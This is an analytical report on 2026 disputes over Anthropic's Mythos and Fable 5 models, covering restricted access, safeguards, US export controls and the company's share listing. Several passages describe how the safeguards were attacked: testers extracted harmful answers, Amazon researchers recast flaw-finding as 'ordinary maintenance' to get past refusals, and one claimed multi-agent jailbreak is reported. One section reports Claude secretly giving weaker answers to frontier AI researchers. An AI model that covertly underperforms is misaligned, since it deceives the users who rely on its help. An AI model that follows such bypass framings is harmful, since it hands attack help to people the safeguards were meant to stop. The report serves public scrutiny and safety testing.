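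Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing had brought a surge of spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had put as much effort into searching with them. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited code for transferring data, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

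So Anthropic's claim holds up well for exploits, which it said had worried it most, and less well for the thousands of discoveries that made the headlines. Even if the warning was broadly accurate, commercial motives may have shaped how Anthropic presented the model. The programme gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to it, and Anthropic planned to charge them once their credits ran out.

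### Who Anthropic chose to protect

Anthropic did not need anyone's approval for the restricted release. Axios pointed out in April that no regulator had forced the company to hold the model back and that other companies might not do the same. This freedom also let Anthropic decide who would be protected first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the named launch partners were all American and that foreign governments and companies soon wanted access too.

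Anthropic answered that it had chosen partners whose software many other people use. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no partner. That is a good reason to start with those partners, but this approach does not help a hospital or water utility whose weaknesses are in its own old or badly configured systems. Anthropic added organisations in healthcare, water and power only in June. It accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like this eventually.

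In April the company also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be best placed to run such work in the medium term. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply without an invitation for one of three levels of access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Members of Project Glasswing are moving to a level called Specialized Access.

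Private control also makes the public depend on the company's own security. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Euronews (2026), they gained access through one of Anthropic's outside vendors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a source showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

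If the source was right, the intrusion may have done little direct harm, but it was a bad sign for the whole approach. Anthropic had said publicly that the model was too dangerous to release, and a group of hobbyists or hackers apparently gained access to it within hours. A foreign intelligence service would have had more skill and more reason to try, and would not have told a journalist. Each additional partner, with its own staff and vendors, also gave outsiders another possible way in, so officials had a fair reason to be wary of adding more partners.

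### How the partner list became a government matter

Anthropic said in its April announcement that it had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. According to Herrera and Nolan, the company consulted security agencies when it chose the roughly 40 organisations that joined the launch partners.

The talks reached the White House on 17 April, when Amodei met Wiles and Bessent. Bessent was interested partly because criminals might use a tool like Mythos to break into banks, and banks could use it to find their weaknesses first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate, and that the Treasury and other agencies hoped to get the model. The White House and Anthropic each called the meeting productive. One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another complained that the company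 was using a "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) described the administration as seeking wider access for itself at that point. Less than two weeks later, the administration opposed Anthropic's proposal to add about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg on the night of 29 April, Lowenkron and Anderson wrote in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

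Officials gave the Journal two reasons. They were worried about security, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many new users without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic responded that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was in collaborative talks with the government about adding partners, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

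The worry about computing power means that the government was competing with other customers for the model while also being responsible for national security, and those roles can conflict. If a water company gets the model a month later because an agency wants faster service, the company and the people it supplies are less secure for that month. It is unclear how much use agencies made of their priority. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that, as late as 10 June, technology leaders at several agencies said the White House had not told them clearly how to obtain or use the model.

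### The approved list and the extra names

After the objections in April, Anthropic began submitting names to the administration. Herrera and Nolan, citing a Washington Post report, write that the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

According to Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, the White House officials who spoke to the Post said that Anthropic took several days to identify the new organisations, and that the administration started considering export controls during that time. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* quotes the Post as reporting that the extra organisations "had already received access" when Anthropic disclosed them. This is the most damaging part of the officials' account, because it means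 they had no chance to object before the organisations got access and could only ask Anthropic to revoke it.

On 2 June Anthropic announced it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. The 111 and the extra 50 add up to 161, so the announcement probably covered both groups. Anthropic wrote that each organisation would have to meet its security requirements before getting access. It also wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government, so a reader would have assumed that the government was content with the whole list.

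A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had always worked closely with the government on expanding access. That may be true in general, but it does not explain why the names were late. Anthropic's best defence is that the arrangement was informal. The reports describe officials approving a list, but not any rule about what the company had to do before adding to it. Even so, Anthropic had known since April that the White House objected to a longer list, and it would have lost very little by sending the 50 names a few days earlier.

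### The telecom company

One of the extra organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. According to later accounts, Anthropic had given the company access, but the first report was vaguer and sounded like a break-in. On 13 June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos.

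Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, identifies the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Of the other two large carriers, KT said it had no such issues, and LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos. SK Telecom had joined Project Glasswing in early June. It said the anonymous claims were unconfirmed and that there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

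The White House made a much stronger claim, telling Axios that the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. There is little public evidence for this. Tom's Hardware found that SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. In 2004 SK Telecom formed a joint venture with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. It later held about 6.6% of China Unicom but sold that stake in 2009. It still has an investment worth about $17 million in the joint venture.

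Tom's Hardware traces the concern to the parent company, SK Group, whose other businesses have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, a memory-chip manufacturer in the same group, received Mythos in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware mentions no demand to cut it off. On the public evidence, "direct ties" looks like an exaggeration, though officials may have had intelligence they could not publish, or a reason to treat a phone company differently because it carries other people's communications.

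Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to cut off the telecom company and that Anthropic did so, but they disagree about whether the government had to threaten it. In Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline*, the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning about the telecom company. The source close to Anthropic says there was no such threat. According to Tom's Hardware, Wired also reported that Anthropic complied immediately without one.

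The difference affects how much warning Anthropic had. If officials threatened export controls in late May or early June, the company knew which legal tool they might use and had reason to be especially careful with its next release. If they only made a request, Anthropic could reasonably have thought that complying had settled the matter. An official could also have mentioned export controls in a way that one side took as a threat and the other did not. Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House did not bring up Chinese access in the June talks about the jailbreak and export controls. That suggests the telecom company mattered mainly as a reason for distrust by then, though an official might have avoided the subject because it involved intelligence.

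### The NSA's push for emergency controls

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the NSA was already urging the administration to go beyond removing one company and impose emergency export controls, according to the Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. They write that the growing list and the discovery of the Korean company had damaged trust between Anthropic and the national security agencies.

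The NSA had reportedly begun using Mythos itself and understood what the model could do. Its two jobs, protecting American networks and spying on foreign targets, also conflict here. American networks are easier to protect when American companies repair their software, but foreign companies that use Mythos to repair theirs become harder to spy on. No report says that this conflict influenced the agency's advice, and the fear that China would get the model is enough to explain the advice.

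Gizmodo recommends some caution about the Post's story, which relies on anonymous sources. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper, as the Post disclosed, and a story about earlier quarrels over Mythos makes Amazon's warning about Fable 5 look less decisive. There is no evidence that he influenced the article. A more ordinary reason for doubt is that the officials had an interest in the story. Critics were calling the order hasty by 15 June, and it helped the administration to show that it had been considering export controls for weeks. The White House's statement to Axios supports the Post's timeline, but the White House is on the same side of the dispute as the officials.

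The government had not settled on controls when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release the model. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. If Anthropic did receive that approval, the NSA had lost the argument, at least until Amazon's chief executive called Bessent on 11 June.

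## The public release of Fable 5 and the plan to list shares

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after writing that it knew of no safeguards strong enough for such a release. The underlying model was at least as dangerous as the one it had withheld in April, and slightly better at breaking into software. Anthropic argued that the protection around the model had improved. It wrote at the end of June that in the month before the launch it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management at Anthropic, said the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

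Anthropic changed its position in only a week, perhaps because the safeguards were already nearly complete. So it relied on tests that were only days old and, in one important case, unfinished.

### What Anthropic was selling

Fable 5 was the strongest model anyone could buy. Stripe, a payments company with early access, told Anthropic that the model had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. According to Fortune (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that it beat nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin".

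Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to Fable 5 and $50 per million that the model wrote, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, but would then have to buy credits. Mythos 5 cost the same. Anthropic also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards.

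One of Anthropic's own tests shows how much depended on the safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026), a safety document for the two models, describes giving several models a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asking for working exploits. Mythos 5 produced one in 88.4% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8, the best model then on general sale, did so in 8.8%. The safeguards were meant to limit a Fable 5 user with bad intentions to the level of help Opus 4.8 could give.

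### How the safeguards worked

Each exchange first went through a probe, a detector that reads the activity inside the model. If the probe found something suspicious, a separate language model read the conversation, and the system used both verdicts to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second check on examples of harmful exchanges, then on attacks devised by its own automated attackers. The company concentrated on long tasks, in which a model carries out many steps of an attack, because these would do the most damage.

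Anthropic's apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Developers who had built Fable 5 into their own software got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up another model to take over. Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the classifiers covered distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy.

The classifiers block a band of harmless requests that Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin annoys customers, but it also means that someone who gets just past the classifier usually gets only something harmless.

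Suppose a developer pastes in the code for an online shop's login page and asks for one of three things. The judgements below follow the categories that Anthropic published after the model returned.

| Request about the same code | Judgement | What the developer sees in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a flaw that a scanner has already found | Clearly benign, since this is ordinary secure coding | Usually Fable 5's answer; sometimes a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, if the request falls within the safety margin |
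| Search the code for security flaws | Ambiguous, since the shop's owner and an attacker could both ask | Often a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, which can find many such flaws itself |
| Write a program that uses the flaw to log in as the administrator | Harmful in the wrong hands | A notice; the request goes to Opus 4.8, which has safeguards of its own and may refuse |

Professional security testers make the third kind of request every day, with their clients' permission. The classifier cannot detect whether a user has permission, so Anthropic blocked such requests for everyone. The second kind is harder to handle because blocking it takes a useful tool away from defenders, while allowing it gives attackers some help. The bypass that led to the 12 June order involved this second kind of request.

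Classifiers can miss an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over many conversations. Anthropic therefore kept all traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, to look for patterns of misuse and new jailbreaks. It promised to log every time an employee looked at this data, to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. This monitoring lets Anthropic shut down an attacker's account, but the attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written.

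### What the testers found

Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. On 12 June it said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking them. The system card describes the main efforts.

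| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |
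| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five more trying another | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then parts of longer attacks |

At the launch, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This is limited evidence about Fable 5, because about 98% of the attempts were against Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier but a different probe. Unlike real attackers, the participants also could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges both limits in the system card.

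The AI Security Institute's result is more worrying. Another of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful questions, and none worked. The institute's experts developed their own method and got answers to such questions within hours. Two days later they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. When Anthropic released the model, they were still testing and were changing the method in a way they thought might succeed. The institute warned against using the time this took to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models, because some of that time went into adapting its methods to long tasks.

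Anthropic could have waited for the institute to finish its test, and a few more weeks might have shown whether a small expert team could build a universal jailbreak. The argument against waiting is that Anthropic already assumed someone would eventually find one, so a longer test would not have settled whether to release the model. But it would have given a better idea of how long the safeguards would last, which was the standard Anthropic had set for itself.

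Anthropic also argued that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's risk to about the level of models already on the market. In the automated test, Fable 5 was far harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, which supports part of this claim. But a successful attacker would gain far more from Fable 5. The risk depends on both the chance of a serious jailbreak and the damage it would allow, and these tests mostly measured the chance.

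Anthropic's judgment about biological weapons was less certain than its launch announcement suggested. The system card concludes that Mythos 5 had not crossed the policy's threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That wording is close to the threshold Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier, although the old threshold also required more destructive weapons. The new threshold may therefore have affected a decision that was already difficult.

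### Complaints from customers

Because of these doubts, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions affected is an average over all users, and a biologist would mostly have been using the older model. Anthropic also told security professionals to use Opus 4.8 for work that could help attackers as well as defenders. It later narrowed the biology classifier, and said the new version blocked many fewer harmless requests.

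On 12 June the company cited these complaints as evidence that its safeguards were strong. The complaints are poor evidence of that, because a classifier can block too many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones. The AI Security Institute had already got harmful answers past safeguards that users found too strict.

Anthropic lost some business because of the data policy. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within days because the retention terms conflicted with its internal policies, Let's Get Spatial reported. Microsoft had committed $5 billion to Anthropic, so it had good reason to want the product to succeed. But a company that works with confidential code and customer data cannot easily let even a trusted supplier keep copies of them for a month.

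### The hidden limits on AI research

Users were angriest about a hidden safeguard. The original system card disclosed that Claude would give less effective answers to people who asked for help developing frontier AI models, without telling them. A researcher who got a bad answer could not have known whether the idea was bad or Claude had deliberately weakened its answer.

Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard by trying different wordings until one works, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with very few false alarms. That may well be true, but the same reasoning would also justify hiding the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic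 had chosen to notify users.

Anthropic told Fortune on 10 June that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It amended the system card the next day. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, which the company did not do.

Anthropic has given several reasons for keeping the restriction. The system card says Claude might speed up other developers whose models are as dangerous but less well protected. A spokesperson told Fortune that the United States and its allies had an advantage in chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries erode it. Anthropic's terms of service also forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and one heading in the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards".

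These reasons are compatible, but they would justify different rules. Anthropic could exempt careful competitors if its only concern were safety, or American ones if its only concern were national security. Its actual rule covers frontier AI development by any customer, which is also the rule it would choose for commercial reasons. The breadth of the rule does not prove a commercial motive, because a classifier that processes only the text of a request could hardly enforce anything more selective. But Anthropic should have expected suspicion when it hid a limit that also protected it from competitors.

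### From the June filing to the November listing

On 28 May Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it confidentially submitted draft papers for a share listing, which allows the US securities regulator to comment on the plans before the public sees them. The filing came before the release of Fable 5, not after it as The Next Web wrote, so the regulator already had the draft when Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most powerful product, and withdrew it three days later.

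Anthropic went ahead with its plan to list shares despite the shutdown, and by October its filing was public. In it, the company warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list almost every possible risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But Anthropic had more reason than most companies to give this warning, after the Pentagon's designation and the June order.

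The company sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November. The price was above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*. Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97, up 17%, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

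The sale was the largest ever. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) initially put it at $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. Anthropic (2026) announced that the total rose to $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. They included Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, whose staff had been unable to use Fable 5 freely in June.

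Investors valued Anthropic at over 50% more in November than two weeks before the June order. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. What The Next Web called a "crisis" was real for customers who lost the model for two and a half weeks, but it did no lasting damage visible in these figures.

### Whether a company can judge its own product

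Critics of Anthropic say that the people who warn about AI also profit from it. This matters less for the warnings, which outsiders can check against other evidence, than for decisions such as the one on 9 June. Anthropic chose the standard of safety, ran or commissioned most of the tests, and decided that Fable 5 had passed. Many of the people involved presumably owned shares, and staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading in November, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. This can affect a decision even if everyone is honest, because people tend to find the profitable answer more convincing when the evidence is finely balanced.

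In launching Fable 5, Anthropic accepted commercial costs for safety by blocking harmless requests and keeping data that customers wanted deleted. It was less willing to accept delay. It hid the limits on AI research because building visible ones would have taken longer, and it launched before the AI Security Institute had finished its work. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and could have afforded to wait a few weeks.

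Anthropic answers that revenue keeps a careful developer at the frontier. It argues that the most powerful models need enormous amounts of computing, and that a company that cannot pay for it loses its influence over how the industry behaves. Anthropic's own commitments to buy computing support the claim about how much is needed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share papers, puts them at roughly $800 billion. That is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

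Commitments on that scale also make it harder for Anthropic to be cautious, because it can meet them only if it keeps selling better models to more people, and each delay puts that at risk. Mowshowitz also interprets the papers to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Three days after filing its first draft, Anthropic had published a paper warning about this process. If he is right, the revenue that is supposed to fund Anthropic's caution depends on the development that the company thinks most requires it.

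Outside shareholders will have limited power to push Anthropic into a reckless release. Mowshowitz writes that its founders hold a special class of shares that should let them run the company more or less indefinitely. But he adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust. That leaves the final say with people who have a great deal of their own money in the company. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) found that the papers for the share listing left the company "wiggle room" on its promise to put humanity's benefit first.

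When Amodei rang the opening bell at Nasdaq, he responded to the doubts by saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Some of the company's oldest supporters are no longer convinced. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it.

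Letting someone else make the decision is a better safeguard against the conflict of interest, and Anthropic proposed a version of this on 10 June, the day after the launch. Under its framework, a government agency could act against a developer whose independent evaluator had not had enough time to test the model properly. The AI Security Institute had described its findings on Fable 5 as interim results from "a compressed testing window". The institute was one of several testers, and no law made it the official evaluator. But if it had held that role and the framework had been in force, the agency would have had a good case for acting against the release.

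## The 12 June order and the jailbreak behind it

The UK AI Security Institute had not finished attacking Fable 5's safeguards when researchers at Amazon found their own way past some of them. Amazon had been selling the model to its cloud customers since the launch, so it had good reason to test them. The government may also have asked it to, since Nolan cites a Politico source who said officials wanted the company's feedback on the new model. Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic probably had no more than two days to respond before the government got involved, though Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, noted that the date of Amazon's first contact was unclear.

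### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy had a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the bypass, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the problem with Fable 5 but said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. If so, the officials acted on what Jassy had meant as one example of a general problem. But this account comes from Amazon's side, which by then had reason to play down its part in the shutdown.

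*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, published by Axios, makes Amazon's warning sound more deliberate. It says Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and on Friday morning. It doesn't name those companies or describe what they said, so they may have found problems of their own or only heard about Amazon's. Five more independent findings would be much stronger evidence against the safeguards than six companies reporting the same one.

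eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reported that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's work, and that the agency concluded users could indeed remove the guardrails. Friday's events then happened mostly by phone. Lutnick's side became public only in July, when Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) published a US official's account.

| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event | Who gave this account |
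|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A source at Anthropic, to Axios |
| Afternoon | Amodei and colleagues argue that the bypass is simple and that other models can do the same things | The same source |
| Before the letter | Lutnick calls Amodei on President Trump's instructions and tells him that export controls are coming | A US official, to Axios |
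| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| Evening | Amodei calls back, having realised that the models will have to go offline; Lutnick replies that this is the goal | A US official, to Axios |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., but the letter came almost three hours later. Officials may have been giving Amodei extra time, or they may have needed it to draft an unusual order. Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the calls were tense. Officials were "unmoved" by Amodei's arguments because they believed Amazon had given them "proof". Nolan reports that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

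### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that before the ultimatum, the government had given no sign that it considered Fable 5 a threat. A senior White House official said the administration had been "begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report quoted by Bracy. Both accounts could be true if the official meant the hours between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, but then the official who told Axios that the talks took place early in the day would be wrong.

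They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), someone familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's position at first was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The source at Anthropic who described the 1 p.m. call mentioned a demand to take the models down, but no option to fix the bypass instead.

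These accounts are closer than they sound, because on that Friday afternoon "fix it or withdraw it" would in practice have meant withdrawing it. A repair was probably impossible in 90 minutes. Anthropic later trained a classifier to block the technique, but it announced the result more than two weeks after the order. Anthropic clearly resisted a withdrawal, since it did not withdraw the models by 2:30 p.m. and wrote that evening that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a commercial product. It is much harder to say whether it also resisted a repair that it probably had no time to make.

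Anthropic could have offered to suspend Fable 5 for a few days while it worked on the problem. None of these accounts mentions such an offer, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to pause its best product three days after launch. It may also have feared setting a precedent, since it thought the bypass was trivial and expected people to find many more like it.

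Anthropic's complaint that it received only verbal evidence is fair but can be misleading. Its source said the caller at 1 p.m. mentioned a "national security threat" without any details. But Anthropic already knew about the bypass from Amazon. By the evening it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, and it had shown Amazon's paper to an outside expert. It apparently lacked the government's own analysis, including whatever the NSA had found, so it could dispute Amazon's results but not the conclusions officials had drawn from them.

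Lutnick's letter did give a reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the letter lacked specific details, because Lutnick identified who might misuse the models but did not explain how the bypass would help them.

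The last dispute is over Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped test the model beforehand. But in Axios' first report, a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object, which is weaker than approval. None of these reports names an official or agency that approved the release.

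Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June executive order, although the order's testing scheme was voluntary. One said the company knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway. But Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that jailbreaks were likely, so any agency that approved the release knew this too. The government could still change its mind on new evidence, even after an approval, but officials needed to show that Amazon had found something worse than the narrow bypasses everyone expected.

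### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Under US rules, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign person on American soil, the law counts this as sending it to the recipient's home country, which is known as a deemed export. Under Lutnick's order, a Canadian engineer using Fable 5 in Ohio therefore counted the same as one in Toronto. Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, but blocking a country is much easier than checking citizenship, which a user's location, email address and credit card do not show. Checking was harder still for business customers, because a company that had built Fable 5 into its own product would have had to check both its staff and its users.

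Anthropic could in principle have set up passport checks and readmitted Americans one by one, but it would have risked prosecution if it had kept serving people while building that system. Many of its foreign employees also lost a tool they needed for work.

Albergotti wrote that Anthropic "chose to remove the models from the market completely". That is true in a narrow sense, but if the official's account of Lutnick's evening call is accurate, the government wanted this result. In that case, American customers lost the model because officials meant to take it offline and used the rule about nationality to do so. Whether export law allows such a use is a separate question.

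Amazon's finding also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the abilities that a bypass of Fable 5 might expose. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5, or because they were already unhappy about who had access to it.

### The jailbreak on X

The Next Web's timeline blamed the order on Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak, not Amazon's. Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get Fable 5 to answer questions about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. The evidence was screenshots and what Pliny said were the model's hidden instructions.

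Anthropic told SecurityWeek, in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. Users have long been able to talk language models out of refusing requests, but Fable 5's classifiers are separate systems, and persuading the model does not switch them off. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. This is the company's own assessment, but the distinction between the model's refusals and the classifiers is sound. Pliny's claim was therefore different from Amazon's finding, because Amazon had obtained help with software flaws that the classifiers were supposed to block.

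The Next Web had named the right source three days before its timeline appeared, in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report about Jassy's warning to Bessent. The timeline then said that Anthropic had reviewed the technique posted on X and found only minor, known vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had made that remark about Amazon's bypass. Pliny's post may have made officials more nervous, or some of the other companies that called them may have mentioned it, but none of the officials quoted in these accounts cites it as a reason for the order.

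### What Amazon's bypass could do

The most detailed public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She co-wrote the international standards for reporting software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

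According to Moussouris, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thinks defenders need this kind of help and that Fable 5 was right to give it. Kahn points out that attackers could use the same process, since the model has to find a flaw before repairing it.

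Anthropic tested whether the bypass had given Amazon anything that other models could not. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

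These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the bypass might have produced on harder targets. A much stronger model cannot do better on a test that contains only flaws a small model can find. The officials needed to know whether the same approach would work on important software with undiscovered flaws, and Anthropic's comparison does not show whether a Mythos-class model might find something there that Haiku 4.5 would miss.

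Anthropic's first description of the bypass was also incomplete. On 12 June it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it disclosed the one demonstration but still described the episode as routine defensive work. Anthropic also called it "borderline", which is more accurate than "routine" because the company's own classification places a demonstration for a single simple flaw between ambiguous and clearly harmful requests.

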